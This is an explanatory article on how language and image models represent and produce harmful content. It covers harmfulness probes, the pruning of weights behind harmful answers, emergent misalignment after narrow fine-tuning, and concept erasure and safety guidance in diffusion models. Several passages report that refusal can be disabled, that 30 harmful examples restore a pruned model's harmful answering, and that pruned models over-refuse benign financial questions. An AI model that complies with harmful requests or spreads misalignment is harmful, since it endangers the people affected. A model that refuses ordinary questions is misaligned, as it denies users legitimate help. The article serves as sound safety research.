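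The researchers also tried the harmless rewrites from Wang and colleagues, which keep the structure of the harmful originals. On these, the untrained network scored near chance and later checkpoints generally did better. This is the study's best evidence that the model learns something about harm that word choice and sentence structure don't explain. The model may learn much of this before alignment training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares models before and after that stage and finds that harmfulness was detectable beforehand, with no systematic improvement afterwards.

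The seven categories shared a component but stayed distinct throughout training. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs formed a fairly tight group. Discrimination and hate speech were further out, and privacy was the furthest from the rest. The project's interactive charts, *Harmfulness Score vs Deviation*, show separately how far each category lies along the general harm direction and how far it lies off it. Privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm when alignment training began, but they were still separate from it in the finished model.

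The common baseline may inflate the shared component here too. It is less likely to explain privacy's position, since all seven categories used it. But the broad arrangement was already visible in the untrained network, so some of it must come from the prompts. Pace and colleagues leave open whether privacy stands apart because of the dataset or because the model represents it differently.

They also used the directions to steer the finished model, which refused about 31% of a mix of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints didn't control refusal reliably, but those from about 100,000 training steps onward worked better. Adding harmfulness could push refusals close to 100%. Subtracting it lowered them only modestly, so harmfulness may be only one of several reasons the model refuses.

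### Harmful texts grouped by meaning

Harm categories could have different directions simply because their texts differ in meaning. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 80,539 harmful texts from 23 language models and sorted them into 15 categories. When they converted the texts into vectors that represent meaning and plotted them in two dimensions, most categories formed recognizable clusters. Hate, privacy and sexual content were compact and well separated, while fraud and illicit activity were more spread out and partly overlapped with other categories.

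This resembles the Olmo result, in which privacy stood apart and several kinds of crime lay close together. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the two projects used different texts and category definitions. The plot uses t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring texts together but can distort the distances between clusters. The vectors also represent the finished texts, not the activations of the models that wrote them.

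The plot includes no harmless texts, so it can't be dominated by a difference from harmless text that all the harms share. Each of the 55 probes compared one harm with harmless prompts from Alpaca, and the probes were nearly parallel. *HarmProfile* instead compares harms with one another and finds clusters. Both results are possible in the same model, because harm categories can differ clearly from one another while all lying in roughly the same direction from a distant set of harmless prompts.

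## Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

A probe can detect information that a model never uses to generate text. Orgad and colleagues test what the model does use by pruning a small number of weights and grading its subsequent answers. If the weights needed for malware answers are also needed for hate speech, the two categories share part of the mechanism that produces text, regardless of the angle between their directions.

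### Choosing the weights

For a given request and harmful answer, the loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer. Each weight W then gets an importance score:

I(W) = average over examples of W × ∂L/∂W

The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Setting W to zero changes the weight by −W, and so changes the loss by roughly −W × ∂L/∂W, which is the score with its sign reversed. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10% less probable. If the gradient were +0.2, deleting the weight would make the answer more probable. The team therefore keeps the sign and prunes only weights with negative scores. The estimate is for one small change at a time, so it can rank weights but can't predict the effect of removing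 thousands at once.

To spare the weights that ordinary answers need, the team computes a second set of scores on 412 Alpaca instructions, this time ignoring the sign:

pruned set = top q of weights for harmful answers, minus top p of weights for benign answers

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, q was 0.004% and p was 0.07%. Across the three main models, the final pruned set was about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-weight model. By these figures, the subtraction removed roughly three quarters or more of Llama's original list, so most of the weights with the greatest effect on its harmful answers evidently matter for ordinary answers too.

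Copies of the models with refusal disabled generated the harmful answers in response to AdvBench requests. The team used 412 requests to score the weights and another 100 to choose p and q. It looked for the values that gave the highest accuracy on trivia questions while keeping the StrongREJECT harmfulness score below 0.1.

### What pruning removed

The main test used requests from another dataset, HEx-PHI, in five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. An aligned model refuses most of these requests, which would hide any change in its ability to answer them. The team therefore measured harmfulness after supplying the start of a compliant answer, disabling refusal, or both.

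With only the opening in place, pruning cut Llama's average harmfulness from 0.55 to 0.04. Some of that drop came from refusal returning, because pruned models often broke off and declined. When the team also disabled refusal, the best settings cut Llama's harmfulness by 97% on the AdvBench requests used for tuning. The effect was much smaller on new requests from HEx-PHI, where Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen2.5 models scored 0.13 (14 billion parameters) and 0.46 (32 billion) on HEx-PHI. Pruned models that could not refuse often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

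Two controls make it unlikely that any small deletion would have the same effect. Pruning random weights of matching size in the same parts of the network changed almost nothing. Pruning the next weights on the harmful list also reduced harmfulness, but by less, especially in the Qwen models and with refusal disabled.

In a third control, the team tried to prune factual recall using 1,000 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Harmfulness fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy, so the method doesn't cleanly isolate every ability it targets. But factual recall is a very broad ability, and harmful answers need facts. A narrower benign skill, such as giving cooking advice, would be a closer match for harmful answering. Orgad and colleagues accept that other capabilities may be just as separable.

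Pruning modestly lowered scores on most benchmarks of general ability. Trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and instruction following declined most. Pruning also caused damage that standard benchmarks don't measure. On harmless questions about financial advice, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but the smaller one apologized in 73% of its replies, which it had never done before pruning.

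### From one category to another

To test category transfer, the team split the scoring data by category and left out requests that also belonged to the test category. For example, when it pruned for malware and tested on privacy violations, it dropped requests to write malware that steals personal data. This removes the kind of overlap that makes transfer between I2P categories hard to interpret. The team ran the tests with refusal disabled and the answer already begun, so extra refusals can't easily explain the results.

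Pruning for any single category substantially reduced harmful answers in other categories, and the paper reports this transfer across "almost all domain pairs". For instance, removing the malware weights also reduced the model's hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content.

The weight sets for different harm categories also overlapped, as measured by the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the index was substantial for malware and physical harm, and near zero for a harm category and trivia. All three models showed the same ordering. The method explains part of this difference, because its subtraction step removes weights that matter for everyday instructions, which are the ones a harm category would most likely share with trivia. It less easily explains the overlap between two harm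 categories.

It is less clear what the categories share. The pruned weights might encode something common to harmful content, or they might support complying with any request the model was trained to refuse. The refusals of financial questions favour the second explanation. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those for insider-trading strategies, and Orgad and colleagues tie the pruned mechanism to the topics a model has learned to refuse. If so, violence and fraud would share weights in a chat model partly because its developers trained it to refuse both.

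A shared format could also contribute, because all the answers used for scoring came from one dataset and from copies of the model altered in the same way. Testing on HEx-PHI makes a purely stylistic explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Pretrained and aligned models

If refusal training creates this shared set of weights, the weights should be harder to separate from other abilities in a model without that training. The team tested this by pruning at many strengths and recording how far harmfulness fell for a given loss of trivia accuracy. With a loss of at most 5 percentage points, pruning cut harmfulness by 47.5% in pretrained Llama and 92.2% in the aligned version. It still cut harmfulness by 82.3% in the aligned version when refusal was disabled.

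The Qwen models fit this pattern less well. In the pretrained 14-billion-parameter model, pruning reduced harmful answers by 93.5% for the same loss in performance, close to the 96.3% in the aligned model. But this pretrained model already refused or gave warnings in 48% of its answers, and the team suspects that its pretraining data included material from alignment training.

The results for OLMo-3-7B are more detailed because its developers released versions from successive training stages. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 10 points. The team disabled refusal only in the last three versions.

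| Latest training stage | Reduction with answer already begun | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimization | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Pruning after this stage helped mostly by raising the rate of refusals and warnings from 46% to 96%, and most of the benefit disappeared once the team disabled refusal. Preference optimization then trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. From this stage on, pruning worked even with refusal disabled. The three versions had similar harmfulness scores before pruning (0.60 to 0.64 with refusal disabled), so different starting points don't explain why pruning worked better in the later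 versions.

Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi found that the same model had directions for harmfulness long before alignment training began. The two results are compatible if a model can detect harmful text well before the weights for writing it become separable from the model's other weights.

Each version in the table has also had more training than the one before. Orgad and colleagues caution that only a controlled experiment could separate the effect of alignment from that of further training, and they leave open whether preference optimization is responsible. Their best evidence against a general training effect is Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developers tuned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. With refusal disabled, pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 39.7% for the same 10 points. But Mistral differs from the other models in many ways besides safety training,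 so this comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment either.

How well pruning separates harmful answering from general ability also depends on model size. Among aligned Qwen2.5 models, it failed at 1.5 billion parameters, worked at 7 billion with a significant loss of utility, and separated the two most cleanly at 14 and 32 billion.

### Writing, refusing, explaining and detecting

The team applied the same method to three other abilities: refusing a harmful request, explaining why it is harmful, and answering yes or no when asked whether it is harmful. The weight sets for the four abilities barely overlapped, with every Jaccard index below 0.033. The next table shows how pruning only the weights for harmful answers affected the other abilities.

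| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Benign requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Requests to explain that the model refused | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

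The paper describes detection and explanation as largely intact. This is fair for detecting harmful requests, but the pruned Llama model also labelled about a third of benign requests harmful, consistent with its new reluctance to give financial advice. Both pruned models also refused almost every request to explain a harm, so the researchers had to write the start of an explanation to show that the models could still produce one.

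Pruning the refusal weights had the opposite effect on harmful answers, raising their score to between 0.64 and 0.78 depending on the model and method. Harmful answering and refusal can therefore each be removed without removing the other. The other abilities are harder to separate. Removing Llama's explanation weights also brought its harmfulness score down to 0.03, because the model became incoherent on harmful topics while still answering trivia normally. The team found no way to remove detection from Llama without ruining its general language ability. It could do so in Qwen, which then no longer labelled any harmful request as harmful. Qwen's explanations of the harm still averaged 4.5 out of 5, although a request for an explanation implies that there is a harm to explain.

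In all three models, pruning refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as pruning them in every layer. For the weights behind harmful answers, the pruning had to cover 16 consecutive layers of Llama's 32, and in the Qwen models no consecutive half of the layers was enough. Orgad and colleagues conclude that refusal works like a gate at one point in the model, while the weights behind harmful answers are spread across many layers.

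*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) also describes a gate, but in the final layer, where a small set of neurons either lets the harmful text through or produces a refusal. Orgad's team found the critical refusal layers near the middle of Llama. The 2026 paper uses causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular component. The two methods may be identifying different points on one path, since a decision made in the middle layers still has to reach the output.

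### Why the weights are necessary but not sufficient

The subtraction step excludes the weights for grammar, facts and following requests from the pruned set, so the model depends on both sets of weights to write harmful answers.

Even that dependence is not permanent. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much of the ability, so the knowledge behind the answers must have survived pruning. But the recovered answers were often less useful than they looked. A second language model rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, and the median was 9 out of 10 for models fine-tuned without pruning. Models pruned before fine-tuning scored lower, and more of their answers had the expected headings and numbered steps but little usable content.

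StrongREJECT scores often didn't reflect this difference. For example, when asked for a poem praising wartime genocide, the unpruned model wrote one and scored 0.36, while the pruned model wrote a poem condemning the genocide and scored 0.47. Since the transfer results also rely on StrongREJECT, small differences between categories deserve little weight.

Fine-tuning weakens safety training too, even when none of the examples is harmful. After training on a general instruction dataset, the unpruned Llama model scored 0.30 for harmfulness and the pruned one 0.04. Pruning helped much less in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 0.22 unpruned and 0.15 pruned.

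### Emergent misalignment

In a separate line of work, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure code and found that it began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the prompts can be as bland as "I am bored" and that later researchers got the same effect from narrow datasets outside programming, such as risky financial advice.

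Orgad and colleagues used three such datasets, covering bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each one, they fine-tuned a model, identified the weights that supported its bad answers, deleted those weights from the original model and fine-tuned the pruned model on further examples. They then asked open-ended questions and counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training data. For example, dubious investment tips from a model trained on risky financial advice would not count.

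After training on extreme sports, one unpruned model answered a question about making a quick buck with a counterfeit-goods scam, while its pruned version suggested buying items cheaply and reselling them. Pruning reduced the spread of harmful answers to unrelated questions overall, but the pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour as thoroughly as unpruned ones, even on the examples used to choose the weights. In most cases, pruning weights chosen with one dataset also reduced the spread from training on another. The weight sets for the three datasets overlapped more with each other than with those for trivia.

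To test whether these are the same weights as the ones behind harmful answers, the team took models already pruned for harmful answers and fine-tuned them on the three narrow datasets. Emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less than when the team pruned the weights found from the narrow data.

Two shared structures would explain this better than relearning does: one for complying with harmful requests across harm categories, and one for spreading bad behaviour across fine-tuning domains. They may have some weights in common, which would account for the occasional reductions. Relearning is a possible reason, since 30 examples were enough to bring back much of a pruned model's harmful answering and the narrow datasets had 5,000. But the models pruned for emergent misalignment went through the same fine-tuning and kept most of their advantage.

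Earlier versions of the paper conflated these. A version listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, and one listed by another conference, ICML, was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. Both abstracts say that the compression of harmful abilities into few weights explains emergent misalignment, and that pruning "harm generation weights in a narrow domain" reduces it. That phrase appears to mean the weights found from data such as bad medical advice, but a reader could easily take it to mean the weights behind harmful answers in general. In the summary of a talk, Orgad (2026) made the weaker claim that compression "partially explains" emergent misalignment.

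The current title replaces "unified" with "shared across harm types", and the abstract now refers to shared components and treats emergent misalignment as a separate extension of the analysis. The evidence supports this narrower wording. Pruning for one harm weakens others, but this can happen without a single mechanism behind all of them, and the shared weights do not account for every way a chat model can go wrong.

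## Erasing single concepts from image generators

When Orgad and colleagues pruned a chat model to reduce its malware answers, it also produced less hate speech. The nearest counterpart in image generation is concept erasure, which changes a generator so that it no longer produces a named concept, such as nudity or an artist's style. If image generators used the same weights for different harms, as chat models seem to, erasing nudity should also reduce violent and hateful images.

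### How ESD retrains a generator

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, is an early method that later papers still use as a baseline. It needs only the name of the concept c and no example images. The goal is to make an image x less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with c:

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x / (probability that x shows c)^η

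If two images were equally probable before erasure, and one has a 90% chance of counting as nudity and the other a 9% chance, setting η to 1 makes the second image ten times as probable as the first.

A diffusion model predicts noise instead of probabilities, and for noise the goal becomes

target(z, c) = ε(z) − η × (ε(z, c) − ε(z))

where ε is the prediction of a frozen copy of the original model. This resembles the guidance formula given earlier, with the sign reversed. In each training step, the copy under training draws a partial image for the word "nudity". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image with and without the word, and the program adjusts the trained copy so that its prediction for "nudity" moves toward the target. The team used 1,000 such steps.

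In the earlier example, one component of the prediction was 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and guidance raised it to 0.95. With η at 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, guidance now gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, so the word pushes the image away from the concept.

The effect also depends on which weights the training may change. The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Retraining only these layers mostly removes a concept when the prompt names it, which suits an artist's style. Retraining the other layers removes it more globally, which suits nudity, since many I2P prompts lead to nude images without mentioning it. Out of 4,703 I2P images, the number with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134 after this second kind of retraining.

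Raising the erasure strength η from 1 to 10 removed more nudity (92%, up from 83%) but also increased the loss of accuracy on images of ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

Closed-form edits erase a concept without training the model. Cross-attention multiplies the prompt's vectors by fixed matrices, so these methods can solve directly for new matrices that process "nudity" like a neutral phrase and change the results for other prompts as little as possible. UCE does this, and RECE also searches for vectors that still produce the concept and removes those too. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that erasing one concept takes 40 minutes with ESD and 3 seconds with RECE.

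### Damage close to the erased concept

The most systematic evidence for separateness comes from Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They treated concepts as points in a graph and measured how much erasing each one damaged the others. Their 25 concepts form five groups of five: dog breeds, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. For each concept they generated 500 images and counted how often an image classifier had the right answer among its top five guesses. The link from an erased concept e to another concept j is the drop in that score:

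Δ(e, j) = score for j before erasing e − score for j after erasing e

Erasing "English springer" reduced its own score to zero and significantly lowered the scores of the other dog breeds. Scores for most concepts in the other groups barely changed. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", whose scores fell whichever concept was erased. The original model already drew these two badly, scoring about 60% on them and near 100% on most others.

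The same pattern held in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and it held whether the team redirected the erased concept to an empty prompt, a related concept or an unrelated one. The links were also asymmetric, so erasing one concept could hurt a second more than erasing the second hurt the first.

Erasing one concept may damage others more than these scores suggest. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten easily distinguished objects one at a time, including a golf ball, a church and a French horn. Accuracy on the nine remaining objects fell from 78% to 63% on average, and to 49% when the French horn was erased. They counted only the classifier's first guess, which can reveal milder damage that a top-five score misses.

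A bigger gap is that the experiment doesn't show whether erasing one harm category damages another. Bui and colleagues erased "nudity" and "gun" with little effect on most of the 25 concepts they tested, but all 25 are harmless. Locality predicts that erasing violence will damage hate if the two are as close as two dog breeds, but not if they are as far apart as a dog and a fire engine.

### Violence as several concepts

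Image generators may not represent a category like violence as a single concept. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides violence into modes such as bloodshed, gunfights and riots. It shows that two existing methods, SAFREE and TRCE, mainly suppress bloodshed and leave much of the rest. It would therefore be surprising if erasing violence also erased hate.

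However, the evidence for this is a handful of example images. Kil and colleagues roughly measured how much the divisions within violence matter. Their method, which guides the image during generation, normally handles blood, weapons, fighting and distress as separate parts of violence. Merging these into one average lowered its success rate only from 88.3% to 85.0%, a difference of two images out of 60. The same change reduced the number of successes by seven images for self-harm and did not reduce it for sexual content, so by this measure self-harm is more fragmented than violence.

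Yin and colleagues found violence and illegal activity harder to erase than nudity. They used ordinary I2P prompts and erased each concept separately with ESD:

| Concept | Prompts | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 142 | 92% | 14% | 85% |
| Violence | 101 | 43% | 27% | 37% |
| Illegal activity | 98 | 38% | 29% | 23% |

They attribute the difference to the more complex meaning of the last two concepts. But they also measured nudity with NudeNet, which detects almost exactly what ESD removed, and the other two concepts with Q16, which is much broader. With Q16, an image that no longer shows a crime but still looks grim could count as a failure.

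Cai and colleagues, by contrast, found that ESD left less violence than sexual content, with 6.3% of images flagged for violence prompts and 16.4% for sexual prompts. The five other erasure methods with usable figures in their paper all left more violence than sexual content. Their 6.3% for violence is also well below the 27% that ESD left in the other paper, from a similar starting point. Differences in how strongly each team applied ESD, and to which words, are a likely cause.

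### Success rates by category

In November 2026, Kil and colleagues published a comparison that used the same judge for all seven I2P categories. One of its eleven rows is the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE and RECE edit weights, and the other eight intervene during generation. Four of the eight are Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at different strengths, and another is EBSG, the team's own method. The figures are rounded percentages of images that the judge rated safe or only partly in violation, so higher is better.

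| Method | Hate | Harassment | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual | Shocking | Illegal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25 | 25 | 37 | 43 | 68 | 15 | 32 |
| UCE | 25 | 23 | 37 | 43 | 60 | 20 | 28 |
| RECE | 28 | 30 | 65 | 38 | 62 | 27 | 13 |
| SLD, weak | 23 | 27 | 40 | 37 | 70 | 20 | 35 |
| SLD, medium | 23 | 28 | 68 | 45 | 82 | 25 | 25 |
| SLD, strong | 38 | 22 | 72 | 37 | 83 | 32 | 32 |
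| SLD, maximum | 30 | 18 | 68 | 5 | 87 | 27 | 42 |
| SAFREE | 43 | 28 | 73 | 37 | 83 | 82 | 35 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 43 | 32 | 83 | 38 | 90 | 78 | 38 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 42 | 15 | 62 | 38 | 88 | 70 | 32 |
| EBSG | 67 | 63 | 88 | 58 | 98 | 93 | 47 |

Sexual content has the highest rate in almost every row, but it also has the highest rate in the unmodified model. EBSG gained 30 points over that model on sexual content, just over 50 on violence and 78 on shocking images. Its smallest gains were 15 points each, on self-harm and illegal activity, so violence is not among the hardest categories here.

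A low score doesn't always mean that the harm survived, because images that have lost the subject also count as failures. For illegal activity, RECE cut full violations from 65% to under 2%, but 85% of its images were no longer relevant. RECE scored much better on sexual prompts, even though the rate of full violations stayed at 28%.

Each category has only 60 prompts, so one image changes the score by 1.7 points. The team also set up every method for the category it was tested on, so the comparison doesn't test transfer between categories. It shows that the same method can work much better on some harms than on others, which could happen whether or not the harms share a mechanism.

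### What else changed when ESD erased nudity

The appendix to the ESD paper comes closer to a transfer test. Gandikota and colleagues erased "nudity" and then ran the prompts for all seven I2P categories. The table gives the percentage of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged. The last column is for a model with 20 harm terms erased, including "violence", "blood" and "theft".

| Category | Unmodified | Nudity, η = 1 | Nudity, η = 10 | Nudity, cross-attention only, η = 3 | 20 harm terms, η = 1 |
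|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 25 | 13 | 30 | 17 |
| Harassment | 34 | 16 | 15 | 29 | 16 |
| Violence | 43 | 37 | 26 | 41 | 24 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 32 | 18 | 35 | 22 |
| Sexual | 35 | 16 | 8 | 23 | 17 |
| Shocking | 52 | 41 | 27 | 46 | 16 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 29 | 16 | 32 | 22 |

Rates fell in every category, even at the weakest setting. One possible reason is that nude images generated from other categories' prompts count toward those categories' rates. The size of the drops is roughly consistent with this explanation. At η = 1, the number of images with exposed body parts fell by 662, or 14% of all images, while the rates in the table fell by 5 to 19 percentage points.

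Co-occurrence with nudity is a less convincing explanation for harassment, which fell by 18 points, almost as much as sexual content. To explain the whole drop, at least 18% of the original harassment images would have to contain nudity and nothing else objectionable. Some of the rest may come from Q16 reacting to the whole picture, since an erasure that makes images blander could lower its score without removing any harassment. At η = 10, general damage to the generator is also a serious alternative explanation, given the 34% loss of accuracy on ordinary objects.

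The table merges the two detectors, so it doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. But erasing the 20 terms instead of only "nudity" lowered violence from 37% to 24% and shocking images from 41% to 16%, while sexual content stayed about the same. If erasing nudity had disabled something that all harmful images need, adding terms for other harms should have had little effect.

Supplementary results from Kil and colleagues, who also used UCE to erase several categories at once, hint at the opposite. On the 60 sexual prompts, 20 images were full violations when UCE erased only sexual content, 14 when it also erased violence, 9 when shocking content was added, and 4 when it erased all seven categories. The share of irrelevant images rose only from 7% to 13%, so ruined pictures don't explain most of the drop. Erasing other harms seems to have helped erase sexual content.

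A shared mechanism could explain the improvement, but so could the categories' overlapping vocabulary or the further changes to the weights with each additional category. The rate of full violations for shocking content didn't improve in the same way. It was 80% whether UCE erased that category alone or all seven. This test used one image per prompt, with no repeated runs reported, so the pattern is worth following up but doesn't establish much.

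### Entangled concepts

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argued in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (September 2026) that some spread is unavoidable. They recorded cross-attention activations in the middle of Stable Diffusion's U-Net for prompts about an object, such as a horse, and about similar objects, such as a donkey or a foal. Their entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the object's activations that lie close to those of a similar object. It was 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

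From this they derived a lower limit on the damage:

γ ≥ κ × (1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest chance, across all prompts, that the model still produces the erased object, γ is the average shift in the activations of other concepts, and L is how sensitive the output is to such shifts. The argument is that erasing an object must move all of its activations by some minimum distance, and that a fraction κ of them lie in a region shared with other concepts, so the activations of those concepts move too.

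The formula needs a further assumption about how the other concepts are distributed, because κ is a share of the erased object's activations, whereas γ is an average over prompts for all other concepts. If horses share activations with only a few similar animals and the model represents thousands of concepts, the average shift could be tiny.

The measurements are more persuasive than the theorem. Across thirteen erasure methods and five objects, none removed more than 90% of the target while keeping more than 80% of the accuracy on its neighbours. ESD kept 81% on neighbours and 97% on unrelated objects. STEREO, a more aggressive method, removed almost all of the target but kept only 18% on neighbours. STEREO shifted neighbours' activations about three times as much for horses as for castles, and κ is also three times as large for horses.

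These results agree with those of Bui and colleagues, since in both studies erasure mainly damages similar concepts. Wang and colleagues also report a different effect, which involves concepts that merely appear together. A prompt about a jockey at a racetrack can still produce a horse after horses have been erased, because the model associates the context with horses. With an erasure method called SEOT, about a quarter of the images from such indirect prompts still showed the erased object, compared with 59% in the original model. Wang and colleagues don't show that erasing horses damages images of jockeys or racetracks.

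The distinction matters for harm categories. Violence and shocking content may well be neighbours, since both include gore, while sexual content and harassment may only appear together in some images. Entanglement would then predict that erasing one concept damages the other in the first pair, but not necessarily in the second. Wang and colleagues tested only objects and list harmful concepts as an open question, so κ values for these pairs are not yet available.

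### Why one erasure cannot rule out a shared mechanism

Suppose that an image generator's ability to produce nude images depends on the product of two quantities, one used for every kind of harmful image and one used only for nudity. Setting either to zero prevents nude images. If training sets only the second to zero, violent images are unaffected, so the generator appears to handle the two harms separately even though the shared quantity is still there.

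ESD's objective doesn't favour the shared quantity, because it requires only a different output when the prompt is "nudity". Many other methods actively avoid the shared quantity. Bui and colleagues describe a common objective with one term that redirects the erased concept and another that keeps the output for a neutral prompt unchanged. Closed-form edits similarly limit changes for other prompts. Developers also treat damage to other concepts as a defect, so the methods that remain in the literature tend to be those whose effects spread least.

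Some edits may break the link between a word and its image but leave the model able to draw the concept. Changing how cross-attention processes the word "nudity" can have this effect. The horses that reappear from indirect prompts show that the ability to draw a concept can survive an erasure. An edit that only blocks one route to a concept can't reveal what that concept shares with others in later processing.

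Orgad and colleagues designed their pruning experiments in chat models differently. They spared the weights that mattered for ordinary answers but did not protect the other harm categories, so any weights the harms shared could be deleted. An equivalent test for images would select weights for one harm, spare only those that harmless images need, and score each remaining harm with a judge that can tell violence from nudity. It would also need, for comparison, a harmless concept as closely related to the erased harm as the other harms are. Without that comparison, a drop in violence after erasing nudity could simply be the kind of damage that erasure does to related concepts, as when erasing horses also damages images of donkeys.

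## Steering images away from several harms at once

Erasure changes a generator's weights, so testing several harms separately requires a different edited model for each. Safety guidance leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the image while the model generates it. To test directly whether steering away from one category of harm affects another, a researcher can steer away from hate, run sexual prompts and count the harmful images. Xiang and colleagues ran such tests in February 2026, mostly with a guidance method called Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD).

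### How Safe Latent Diffusion works

Schramowski and colleagues built the method on classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step the model makes three noise predictions: one without text, one for the user's prompt c, and one for a string of harmful keywords h. The program moves the image toward the prompt and away from the keywords:

guided prediction = ε(z) + s × (ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ)

γ = μ × (ε(z, h) − ε(z))

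The program sets the weight μ separately for each component of the prediction. If ε(z, c) − ε(z, h) is at or above a threshold λ, μ is zero and that component gets no correction. Otherwise μ is the size of the difference times a large safety scale, capped at 1. The threshold is meant to limit the correction to components where the prompt pulls the image toward the harmful concept.

In the earlier example, one component was 0.2 without a prompt and 0.3 with one, and guidance raised it to 0.95. Suppose the component is 0.35 with the keywords, the threshold λ is 0.01 and the safety scale is 1,000. The prompt value minus the keyword value is −0.05, which is below the threshold, so μ reaches its maximum of 1 and γ is 0.15. The component becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.15) = −0.175. If the keyword value were 0.25 instead, the difference would be above the threshold and the component would stay at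 0.95.

A warm-up period delays the correction so that the model can lay out the picture first, and a momentum term strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. The weak setting waits 15 steps and has a λ of 0, while the maximum setting starts at once and has a λ of 1. That λ lets nearly every component through, so the formula reduces to almost ε(z) + s × (ε(z, c) − ε(z, h)). Xiang and colleagues used the maximum setting for their main comparisons of safety methods.

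The standard keyword string has 20 terms, including "hate" and "cruelty", that cover all seven I2P categories. Using the whole string at the maximum setting, Schramowski and colleagues cut the share of flagged images from 35% to 6% on I2P's sexual prompts and from 43% to 14% on its violence prompts. Combining the categories did not seem to cause a problem.

### Guiding away from the wrong category

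Xiang and colleagues split the keywords by category and tried them separately in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They took 500 sexual and 500 violence prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark originally written for video generators. The table gives the percentage of harmful images, with the changes in percentage points recomputed from the rates. (The paper gives the change for hate plus sexual guidance on sexual prompts as −64.1, which doesn't match its own rates.)

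| Guidance away from | Sexual prompts | Violence prompts | Change, sexual | Change, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 | | |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 | +5.2 | −18.2 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 | −64.0 | −26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 | −7.8 | −46.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 | −2.6 | −34.2 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 | −61.4 | −32.4 |
| All categories | 48.8 | 13.6 | −18.4 | −39.2 |

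The paper focuses on the sexual prompts, where guidance away from sexual content almost eliminated harmful images. Guidance away from other categories did little, and steering away from all the categories at once lost most of the benefit. The paper calls this "harmful conflict" and argues that reducing one harm can increase another.

On the violence prompts, however, guidance from every mismatched category reduced harmful images, and illegal-activity guidance removed about two thirds of them. Hate and sexual guidance worked better together than either did alone. Using all the categories worked better than every option except violence guidance alone. Transfer between categories was therefore substantial when the target was violence but weak when it was sexual content.

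Even on sexual prompts, the evidence that hate guidance makes results worse is weak. The 5.2-point increase is 26 images out of 500. If the two sets of images were independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be almost 6 points. Using the same prompts in both conditions probably narrows that margin, but the paper reports no repeated runs.

### Inconsistency and attenuation

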